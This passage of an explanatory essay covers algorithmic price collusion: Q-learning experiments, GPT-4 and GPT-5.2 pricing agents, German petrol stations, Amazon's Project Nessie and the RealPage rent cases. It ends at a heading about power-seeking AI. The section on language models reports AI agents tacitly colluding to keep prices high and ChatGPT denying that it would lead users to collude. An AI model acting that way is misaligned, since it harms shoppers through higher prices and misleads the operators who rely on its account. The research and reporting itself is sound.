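| Both shops charge €40 | 100 | €1,000 |
| It cuts to €38, and the rival takes a week to notice | 140 | €1,120 |
| It cuts to €38, and the rival's software matches within the hour | 103 | €824 |

The price cut is profitable against a slow rival, at least for that week. If the rival uses matching software, the cut loses money from the first day, so the price stays at €40. The software looks like fierce competition to customers because it always matches the lowest price. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) studied online retailers of allergy medicines and found that those with slower pricing technology charged more for the same products. A slow shop has little reason to cut its price if it knows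 a fast one will react to any cut.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

People write matching rules, and they may understand well how those rules affect competition. Regulators worry more about software that arrives at high prices by itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, in which two sellers set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the simulated traders also used. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it had to learn which price was most profitable in each of 225 possible situations. The programs had no information about demand, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

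To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used a profit index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each of two sellers would earn €100 under competition and €150 if one owner controlled both. If each actually earns €140, the index is 40/50, or 0.8. An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The index doesn't show how much money is involved. If single ownership would raise each seller's profit only to €105, an index of 0.8 would mean just €4 of extra profit per seller.

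Across the settings they tried for learning and experimentation, the index was between 0.7 and 0.9. They then took one typical setting and changed the market:

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers that give little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

The last result is close to competition, because the limited choice of prices alone can raise the index to about 0.12. The theory of tacit collusion also predicts this result for such impatient sellers. The results for three and four sellers are more surprising, because people in laboratory experiments often collude tacitly in pairs but seldom in groups of three and almost never in groups of four or more. Some later experiments, however, found more collusion in larger groups.

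To find out why neither program cut its price, Calvano and colleagues forced one to do so for a single round. The other typically lowered its own price by 13% in the next round, from 1.78 to about 1.54, for a product that costs 1 to make. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Counting later profits, the program forced to cut ended up 3% to 4% worse off on average. This looks like the punishment in the textbook theory, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude in the economist's sense.

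### Punishment or habit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. They also forced one program to raise its price, which helps the other seller. In 960 pairs, the other program still cut its own price before both returned to the old level. About nine in ten pairs returned to the same prices from any starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs were responding specifically to the cut.

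They then calculated each program's best response to its partner. Cutting the price for one round rarely raised profits, as Calvano and colleagues had found. The best longer series of prices would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found a profitable way to undercut each other.

The two studies differ in their findings as well as in their use of the word "punishment". Calvano and colleagues also calculated each program's best reply, and found that in their typical setting the programs lost only about 0.2% of profit on average by not using it. Some of the gap between the studies may come from the training, which in the newer study lasted a fixed two million rounds and restarted regularly. The explanation matters little to customers, who pay the high price either way, but it matters more to regulators.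 If a high price depends on habits that two particular programs formed together, replacing one program should bring it down. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained with different partners and switched off further learning, an index like the one above, but based on prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test with learning left on, profits also collapsed at first, but the programs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

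Other critics doubt that this could happen in a shop. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle when the settings were at the midpoint of the range tested. That is about eight years if prices change every five minutes, or 116 years for a petrol station that changes its price 20 times a day. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm, and only if its competitors are committed to the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing. The experiments with new partners also suggest that training the software in a simulated market first would be of limited help. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which high prices persist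 among any number of Q-learning sellers once they stop experimenting, so the effect isn't limited to one simulation, but this doesn't make the learning any faster.

### Sellers that fear a price war

Large language models avoid the problem of speed because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in almost the same simulated market. In each round, each model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. Each model was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or who was setting the other price.

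Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. How far they rose depended on a few words in the instructions. In one version, the model was instructed to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. In another, the instructions included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower but still well above the competitive level. The index for the second version, calculated from the published profits, is about 0.55.

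The models' notes help to explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a warning against price wars, and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, which might not have influenced prices, and no comparable test is possible with a human manager.

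In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the wording that had produced the highest prices. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. That gives an index of 0.43 and puts profits about 22% above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 still colluded, but less than GPT-4 had with the same wording.

A shopkeeper could end up in this position in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

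Real sellers differ from each other more than two copies of one model do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that language models priced 22% above the competitive level when they were alike. The gap fell to 10% when one seller was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had access to more data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, as did pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one seller led and the other followed. Fish and colleagues found that when two sellers had different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. An owner who notices this has a reason to choose the more aggressive wording, which would push prices down.

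These experiments suggest that, in real markets, the risk should be highest where two or three sellers compete every day, see each other's prices immediately and use similar software. Petrol stations in a small town fit that description well.

### Finding the software in the prices

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the federal competition authority since 2013, and apps show the prices to drivers. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Which stations bought it is not public, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred it from the stations' prices.

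The researchers looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's behaviour changes and stays changed. Suppose a station changes its price five times a day until mid-June and nine times a day afterwards. A new manager could explain that. If the station also starts making smaller changes and responding to rivals' prices within minutes in the same few weeks, software becomes a more likely explanation. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software came onto the market, which supports the method, although it must have misclassified some stations.

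A simple comparison of stations with and without the software could still mislead, because stations may buy it when business is already improving or when a new competitor is about to open. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but has no other connection to its profits. If a chain starts introducing the software across the country, its station in one small town will probably get it too, whatever is happening in that town. The method compares stations using the differences in adoption that come from headquarters' decisions rather than from the stations' own reasons for buying.

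Researchers found that margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost, rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it.

This pattern rules out some innocent explanations. If the software simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. If it mainly gave a station an edge over its rivals, the first in town to adopt it should have gained most. The rise also took about a year to appear, which is roughly consistent with programs, or the managers who adjust their settings, needing time to learn that price cuts were unprofitable.

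The German petrol study is the best field evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, though it doesn't show how. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the software learned its strategy or followed rules written by people, and fast price matching would produce much the same result. The instrument could fail if a chain's headquarters changed something else when it adopted the software, such as telling all its stations to compete less on price. To explain the result, that change would have to affect only the towns where every rival belonged to an adopting chain, which is possible but seems less likely.

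The extra expense for each driver is small. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 28% where both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software. They revised their estimates before publication, so this figure is only a rough guide. If the margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise adds a little over 2 cents. A household in such a market that burns 1,000 litres a year would pay about €22 more. Across many households, that would still be a good deal of money for the stations, and people who drive to work can't easily avoid paying it.

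People can do the same without software. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos (2019) studied petrol stations in Perth, Australia, where the law lets a station set only one price a day. Over several years the market leader, BP, taught its rivals to follow a regular weekly price jump by raising its own price first and waiting for them, and margins rose.

### One rise a day, at noon

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they may lower them at any time. The rule is meant to reduce the number of price changes and make prices easier to compare (Hesse 2026, *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen*). Austria has had a similar rule since 2011. The German rule applies to every station, with or without software, but it prevents much of what the software was good at, moving prices up and down all day.

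The noon rule doesn't seem to have made petrol cheaper. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal government's first evaluation counted six or seven price changes a day and found that prices were steadier but probably not lower. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *ADAC* reports that the motoring club ADAC said in June that the gap between the day's highest and lowest price had reached a record. Prices could be steadier despite the record gap if they now jump once at noon and then fall until the next morning, instead of moving up and down repeatedly.

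The rule may even discourage price cuts. A station that regretted a cut used to be able to raise its price again within the hour. Now it must keep the low price until the next noon, while its rivals can still match the cut immediately. It also has a reason to set a high price at noon, because it can lower the price later that day but can't raise it. In Perth, too, a limit on price changes did not prevent coordination. But drivers who know the pattern can fill up late in the morning, which saves €5 on a 50-litre tank if the gap is 10 cents a litre. None of this shows whether the rule raised or lowered average prices, since the cost of oil was changing too.

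Few people now defend the rule. By July the authorities had penalised hundreds of stations for breaking it (Tageblatt, *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft*, 2026). In August the independent stations called for it to be abolished, citing problems in applying it (Rhein-Zeitung, *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel*, 2026), and ADAC did the same in September. In November the state of Rhineland-Palatinate gave one of its agencies the job of enforcing the rule, with fines of up to €100,000, but also said it considered the rule bureaucratic and wanted to get rid of it (Rhein-Zeitung, *12-Uhr-Regel*, 2026).

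### Project Nessie

Prices at petrol stations rise when all the competing stations use similar software. A very large seller may be able to raise prices alone if it can predict how its rivals will react. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of doing this with an algorithm called Project Nessie, as part of a wider monopoly case that the FTC and 17 states brought in September 2023. Most of the passage on Nessie was blacked out until that November.

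According to the complaint, Amazon knew that other online stores used software to match its prices, and its Nessie algorithm identified products for which those stores were likely to match increases as well as cuts. Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a lamp for $20, and Nessie raises Amazon's price to $21. If the rival's software matches the increase, Amazon keeps the new price. If the rival stays at $20, Amazon returns to $20, having lost a few sales. Because the possible loss is small and brief while the gain can last for months, the strategy can be profitable even if rivals don't always follow.

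The FTC says Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. In April 2018 alone, customers spent nearly $194 million on more than eight million items whose prices Nessie had set. The FTC also says Amazon switched it off during the holiday season and Prime Day sales, when more people were watching Amazon's prices, and back on afterwards. Amazon stopped using it in 2019, but the FTC quotes a senior executive who suggested bringing back "our old friend Nessie" in 2022.

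Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterises the tool. It says Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company ran it on some products for a few years but scrapped it because it didn't work as intended.

Amazon's explanation has some merit. Two programs that keep undercutting each other can drive a price absurdly low, and a company would want to stop that. But the same steps, raising a price and seeing who follows, can also push up ordinary prices. Amazon's explanation is a good one if the prices Nessie started from were mostly below cost, but not if they were already profitable. Amazon has records of those prices, but the public version of the complaint doesn't include enough of them to tell.

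The FTC is challenging Nessie under a broader ban on "unfair methods of competition", which doesn't require an agreement between companies. It doesn't accuse Amazon of agreeing on prices with its rivals. In 2024 Judge John Chun in Seattle allowed all of the FTC's own claims to go ahead, without deciding whether they were true. If the FTC wins on this point, American law would cover some conduct that the rules on tacit collusion don't.

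The trial is due to begin in late March 2027, but the two sides have argued over whether to keep that date. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the dispute arose after a judge in California called the planned January start of a separate state case against Amazon unrealistic. The judge in the FTC case has also faced disputes over which internal documents Amazon can withhold as confidential legal advice, according to Law360's *FTC, Amazon Must Answer Attorney-Client Privilege Questions*. Those disputes matter because much of the FTC's case relies on material from inside the company.

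### What reaches people who shop elsewhere

If the FTC is right, Nessie also raised prices for people who never used Amazon, because rivals' software matched Amazon's increases under a rule the rivals had written to keep their prices competitive. The $1 billion is only Amazon's share, or about $8 for each of some 125 million American households over several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much more the rivals' customers paid.

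While rivals copied its prices, Amazon influenced prices in shops it didn't own. This is closer to a spillover of control than anything at the petrol stations, but it was limited because rivals could have stopped copying Amazon at any time, and because the influence stayed within retail, where Amazon already operated.

The FTC describes a second way in which Amazon's decisions affect prices elsewhere, which needs much less software. It alleges that Amazon makes products harder to find if their sellers offer them for less on another site. Suppose a seller needs $20 for a lamp after fees, and Amazon's fees are $10. The seller charges $30 on Amazon and could charge $22 on its own website, where selling costs only $2. If the lower price would make the lamp harder to find on Amazon, the seller charges $30 on both sites. Amazon denies that its policies raise prices. In *Amazon's Monopoly Problem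 Is Growing*, a critical article in The American Prospect, Knox (2026) reports that sellers consider its fees and policies even worse now than when the case began. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states also sued Amazon over what it charges brands and sellers for advertising (Selyukh (2026), in *The U.S. sues Amazon again*). Sellers may pass on those costs too, but that separate case doesn't concern Nessie.

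### How fast a cost increase arrives

Pricing software also affects how soon shoppers notice a change in costs caused by a tariff, a weaker currency or more expensive oil. Many shops put off small price changes when staff had to print new labels or edit a catalogue, but software makes those changes almost free.

Alberto Cavallo (2018) studied prices at large American retailers that sell both online and in shops. A typical price lasted 6.7 months around 2009 and about 3.7 months by 2014–2017. Prices changed more often for products that shoppers could easily find on Amazon, and they followed petrol prices and exchange rates more closely than before. Cavallo argues that online competition and pricing algorithms together push retailers to react faster, though his data can't fully separate their effects.

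The main effect on a household is that it pays higher prices sooner. If a family spends $200 a month on goods whose cost rises by 5%, and shops pass on the whole increase, the family will eventually pay $10 more a month. If shops adjust three months earlier than they used to, it pays about $30 extra in total. That is a minor loss for one family, but when costs rise across the whole economy, as they did after the pandemic, inflation shows up sooner and wages have less time to catch up. Central banks therefore have some interest in how shops set prices.

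Faster software should bring price cuts sooner as well, provided that sellers compete. But Severin Borenstein, Colin Cameron and Richard Gilbert (1997) found that, long before stations had pricing software, American pump prices rose quickly when crude oil became more expensive and fell more slowly when it became cheaper. A station that expects its rivals to match any cut within minutes has good reason to keep the old price a little longer when its costs fall. Software could shorten this delay by making prices easier to change, or lengthen it by making every cut less profitable. The German study measured average margins, so it doesn't show whether the delay became shorter or longer there.

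## RealPage and rents in the United States

Many American landlords gave private records of their leases to a single software company, RealPage, which used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. By contrast, German petrol stations and the online shops that matched Amazon could see only their rivals' public prices. Economists' estimates of what coordination through RealPage added to rents range from about $25 to $70 a month for each flat priced with the software.

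### How the software recommended a rent

RealPage, based in Texas and owned by a private equity firm, sells three pricing products. YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which followed in 2020, work similarly. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017, relies mostly on data that each landlord enters. By RealPage's figures, the three products cover about 10% of rented homes in American metropolitan areas, or roughly 4.2 million. In buildings with 20 or more flats, the share is over 30%.

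The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists what YieldStar and AIRM collected: rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and estimates of present and future occupancy. Rivals cannot see most of this. For example, a website might advertise a flat at $1,600 a month, while only the lease shows that the new tenant got the first month free, which lowers the rent to about $1,467 a month averaged over a year. The software took these records directly from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. Landlords had agreed to supply them daily, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats.

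AIRM used one model to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat and two others to predict whether an existing tenant would renew. It combined these forecasts with rents at competing buildings and an estimate of how demand responds to price, then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar flats). Managers reviewed the recommendations daily on a screen with options to accept the rates or review them.

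Landlords were free to reject RealPage's recommended rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite a report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations, a figure RealPage has called greatly exaggerated. A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that managers had given up control, since they might also accept recommendations they found sensible. But the government alleged in its amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) that RealPage put pressure on them. It said that declining a recommendation took more time than accepting it, that RealPage pushed clients to switch on automatic acceptance, and that RealPage's pricing advisers acted as a check on managers who wanted to charge a different rent.

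Some features worked against rent cuts. The software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and a price ceiling. Its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor, so the government called them a "soft ceiling" and a "hard floor". Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,700. If a building has many empty flats and its own data gives a rent of $1,340, the software recommends $1,400. If the data gives $1,760, the software can recommend $1,760. Another feature raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. The software could also reduce the target number of leases, which would make flats look scarcer than they were.

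### One adviser for competing landlords

The programs in the pricing experiments learned separately, and each had to discover by trial and error that undercutting was unprofitable. A company that advises many competitors can consider from the start how undercutting would affect all its clients.

Suppose a building with 100 flats raises the monthly rent on each from $1,500 to $1,560. Five tenants leave, four for competing buildings with empty flats and one for another city. The building's monthly income falls from $150,000 to $148,200, but its competitors gain four tenants who pay $6,000 a month between them. If all the buildings use the same adviser, its clients are $4,200 a month better off as a group. The adviser would therefore recommend the increase if it maximised its clients' total profit, but not if it maximised each client's profit separately.

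It isn't publicly known whose profit RealPage's software maximised. RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rent, and that it uses combined, anonymous data to estimate how tenants respond to price. These statements describe the software's inputs but not its goal. Better data could also raise rents without any coordination. A landlord who learns that every building nearby is full will charge more for the last empty flat, even if he cares only about his own income.

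Before they had such software, landlords shared information by calling other buildings to ask about rents and vacancies. RealPage itself also collected data through such calls. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told each other, on request, what they last charged. But RealPage received actual leases from thousands of buildings, while a phone call produces a few figures that may be out of date or untrue.

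The shared adviser also matters in court, because when separate programs arrive at high prices, there may be no agreement for a prosecutor to find. Here every landlord had signed a contract with RealPage and supplied data under it, and some apparently understood that this might be illegal. One landlord, quoted by the Justice Department, said he liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, and called that "classic price fixing".

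### What happened in buildings that used it

Calder-Wang and Kim have produced the most detailed study of the effect on rents. They used annual data on rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019, when the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats. No public list showed who used pricing software, so they searched archived conference surveys, press releases and social media pages to find out when each management company adopted it. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings and all of the 20 largest management companies used it.

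They first compared buildings that used the software with buildings of similar quality in the same city that didn't. Buildings with the software charged less and had fewer empty flats during the recession of 2008–2010, but charged more and had more empty flats during the recovery of 2014–2016. The recession results are good evidence that the software helps landlords respond to the market, because a group of landlords that only wanted to keep rents up would not have cut them faster than everyone else.

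The results for the recovery are ambiguous, since both a quick response to strong demand and coordination would raise rents. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at how many nearby buildings used the same software. Where more did, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the software had only helped landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The number of nearby buildings using the other main product had no significant effect. This comparison is useful because neighbourhoods full of YieldStar users probably resemble those full of LRO users in most other ways. Still, the pattern could arise if costs happened to rise more in places where one product was popular.

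Their last test used a model of how renters in ten cities choose between flats. They used the model to infer the cost of providing each flat from its rent, assuming either that the landlord maximised his own profit or that he maximised the joint profit of all landlords using the same software. Under the right assumption, the inferred costs should be unrelated to features of the competition that don't affect costs. In the years before RealPage owned both YieldStar and LRO, the joint-profit assumption fitted the data better for the users of each program. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups of users. After RealPage bought LRO, the test was inconclusive, which makes sense if the company ran the two systems separately for years, as it says it did.

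Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though $25 a month for 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.26 billion. One possible reason the figure isn't larger is that apartment buildings are usually almost full. A landlord with two empty flats can't take many tenants from a competitor, so he gains little by trying.

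The study's data show each building's management company only for 2019, so Calder-Wang and Kim had to assume it had always been the same. Where that is wrong, some buildings are counted as users before they were, which probably hides part of the effect. The final test only shows which of two models fits better, and both could be wrong. Without access to the software, Calder-Wang and Kim don't claim to know how coordination came about or whether it was illegal. With two other economists, they have since begun to study how much of the rise came from better information rather than collusion (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*). If most of it came from information, renters paid just as much, but the case for calling it a cartel would be weaker.

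### Why the government's figure was higher

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) reports that landlords used a RealPage algorithm to price nearly one in four flats in multifamily buildings. In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, estimated that price coordination cost tenants in flats priced with the software an average of about $70 a month, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

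The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) starts from two figures in a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If one typical building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its flats falls by 4.79%. If every building does so, demand falls by only 1.93%, because tenants have nowhere cheaper to go. The council drew a straight line between these figures to estimate the fall in demand for any share of flats using the software. At a share of one quarter, the fall is about 4.08%. The council didn't measure rents before and after landlords adopted the software.

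A textbook rule turns these numbers into rents. A landlord who maximises profit takes a margin equal to one divided by the percentage fall in demand, so a fall of 4.79% gives a margin of 1/4.79, or 21% of the rent. For a flat that costs $1,150 a month to provide, a simple version of the calculation looks like this:

| Who coordinates | Fall in demand after a 1% rise in rent | Margin as a share of rent | Rent |
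|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.79% | 21% | $1,453 |
| A quarter of the market | 4.08% | 25% | $1,524 |
| The whole market | 1.93% | 52% | $2,387 |

The first two rows differ by $71, very close to the council's average. The last row suggests why the method may exaggerate. Many people would share a flat or move away long before rents reached $2,387, so landlords would lose tenants faster with each further increase. The council acknowledged that its figures don't change with the level of rents.

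The $25 estimate is probably better because it accounts for which buildings compete with each other. Rents were higher in 2023 than in 2019, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The two estimates aren't independent, since both rely on the same study of how renters choose.

Neither of them shows what rents would be without the software, because both isolate the effect of coordination and leave out the effect of faster responses, which lowered rents in the recession and raised them in the recovery. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman said its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects", according to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. The study supports this claim only for downturns.

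RealPage also blames high rents on a shortage of housing. The shortage very likely explains much more of high rents than the software does, because $25 is less than 2% of a $1,500 rent. But a shortage affects all the buildings in a city, so it doesn't easily explain why those with the software charged more than similar buildings without it. A shortage can also make coordination more harmful, since tenants have fewer places to go and each empty flat matters more.

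Individual accounts describe much larger increases. Prosecutors said that one landlord started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That figure isn't compared with rents in similar buildings nearby, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the software.

### From a news story to a court order

ProPublica published its investigation of RealPage in October 2022, about 17 years after landlords began using pricing software. Tenants soon sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and a federal court in Tennessee took over the combined cases. The judge had to decide which of two legal standards to apply to the alleged scheme. American courts condemn ordinary price-fixing without asking whether it did any harm. For less clear cases they use the "rule of reason", under which the people suing must show that a practice harms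 competition, and the defendants can reply that it has benefits.

The Tennessee court chose the rule of reason. As *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains, the court accepted that the tenants had described coordination between competitors. But the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, and had kept some control over their prices. Nothing forced them to comply, and the technology was new. Evidence about actual rents therefore mattered much more than it would in a case about a secret meeting. McQuade (2025), in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that existing law doesn't deal adequately with such schemes and that new laws should target their critical features without burdening the rest of the software.

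The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024. They alleged that it had made unlawful agreements with landlords to share private data and align prices, and that its data had helped it monopolise the market for rent-setting software. In January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants. The case began under President Biden and continued under President Trump.

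On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage filed a settlement. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). Federal competition suits mostly aim to change what a company does, and people who were overcharged have to sue for damages themselves. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026).

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the terms. It treats the calculation of a rent separately from the training of the models behind it:

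| Practice | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent from competitors' private data | RealPage must stop, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models on private data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Learning local patterns from private data | The three existing AIRM models may distinguish between states, but not cities. New models may not distinguish between places at all |
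| Price floors and ceilings | Landlords must be able to let rents fall below the floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Surveys of competing landlords | RealPage may not carry out new ones |
| Meetings of landlords | RealPage may not host discussions of pricing strategy or of trends based on private data |

As an exception, if a new building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same outside data for two competing buildings in one area, which would give them a shared basis for their prices.

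A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years and can inspect the software's code. The government can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four if it is no longer needed. The government can also reopen the case within the first five years if the terms have not solved the problem.

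### What landlords can still do

RealPage can still recommend rents to competing landlords and use the rents they advertise. The government expects landlords to compete again once they no longer have each other's private data. The German petrol stations give reason to doubt this. Their prices were public and nobody accused them of pooling private records, yet margins rose where all the competing stations had adopted pricing software. Rents are harder to compare than petrol prices, because flats differ and landlords can hide discounts, so losing the private data should make coordination harder. It will take a few years of rent data to tell whether that is enough to restore competition.

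A group that favours tougher enforcement criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that it fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). RealPage said that the settlement formalised changes it had already made or planned. In the company's statement, Weissman welcomed the government's willingness to "bless the legality" of those changes. This suggests that the terms didn't threaten RealPage's business, though a company would be expected to describe its settlement favourably.

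Landlords have also settled separately. Greystar, the country's largest manager of flats, settled with the Justice Department in August 2025 and later agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Willow Bridge's settlement, filed in July 2026, is stricter than RealPage's in one respect. The company may not use any outside product trained on other landlords' private data, even if the data is old. It also may not attend RealPage's meetings.

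The tenants' own cases ended with settlements worth $359,925,000 for people who rented flats priced with RealPage's software at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants who settled deny the allegations. The court has approved the deal (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements come to about $86 for each of 4.2 million flats, before lawyers' fees. If coordination added $25 a month throughout those seven years, each flat's tenants overpaid by about $2,100. A landlord who expected to pay back about 4% of the extra rent, as here, would have little reason to avoid such software apart from the new restrictions and the cost of years in court.

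Several states are still suing. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and four states could seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whom the private settlements already covered (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In the North Carolina case, RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. The states told the court to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

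### Bans, and a dispute about free speech

San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis acted against rent-setting software without waiting for the courts, and San Francisco banned it in 2024. In October 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that made New York the first state with a ban, which took effect on 15 December. California passed a broader law that year on shared pricing algorithms in every industry. It targets their use in agreements that restrain trade and forbids coercing anyone to adopt a recommended price. Colorado's governor vetoed a ban on rent-setting software.

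In April 2025, RealPage sued the city of Berkeley, California, over its ban, and that November it sued New York State. Newsday quotes New York's law as banning software that "recommends rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease terms". By that wording, the law goes well beyond the federal settlement, which lets RealPage use public data to recommend rents.

RealPage argues that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and describes the company's business as giving advice about renting properties. According to Multifamily Dive, the state asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case, saying that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow. RealPage replied in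 February that the state couldn't escape the First Amendment by calling its law an antitrust measure (Vickers, 2026, *RealPage says 'antitrust' label can't block NY rent-setting law challenge*).

Both RealPage and the state have a point. A consultant who tells a landlord to charge $1,600 is clearly engaging in speech, and it would be odd if the same advice lost all protection because a computer worked it out. But courts have never treated illegal price agreements as protected speech merely because people make them in words. The state's position is strongest where one adviser uses competitors' private data to advise all of them, and weakest where a law forbids a recommendation based on rents that anyone can look up.

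### How far the effects and the company's influence spread

The software's effects first spread beyond the rental market through household budgets. A tenant who pays $25 a month more in rent has $300 a year less to spend on everything else, and one who pays $70 more has $840 less. Tenants can't easily put off paying rent as they could put off buying a lamp, and moving to a cheaper flat also costs money. Tenants in other buildings may also have paid more, because a landlord without the software can charge more when his competitors do. Calder-Wang and Kim's total leaves those tenants out. The flats that stayed empty are a further loss.

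The software's political effects came through a ProPublica story published in October 2022. Before then, few tenants could have known that software had recommended their rent. Within about two years, senators had held hearings and introduced bills, cities had passed bans, and Kamala Harris had promised during her presidential campaign to act against rent-setting algorithms. Anger about high rents was already widespread and would have affected elections anyway, but the story gave it a specific target. That target was possibly more convenient than the housing shortage, because a city council can ban software more easily than it can approve new apartment buildings that nearby voters may oppose.

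RealPage gained an unusual position in the rental market because it advised competing landlords on millions of rents. That influence never extended to other markets, and the software was used only for renting. RealPage did try to influence the rules by lobbying lawmakers and going to court. It also used one legal result to fight other cases. According to Common Dreams, its complaint against New York cited the pending federal settlement on the third page.

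A court victory for RealPage would be closer to a spillover of control than higher rents are, because it could affect people who have nothing to do with the company. If courts decided that a recommended price is protected speech, states might also find it harder to regulate pricing software for groceries or hotel rooms. But judges would make that decision, and any company facing a ban can hire lawyers and lobbyists, whether or not it sells algorithms. So far the authorities have gained more control over RealPage, including the right to read its code, than it has gained over them.

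## What these cases can and cannot show about AI systems that seek power

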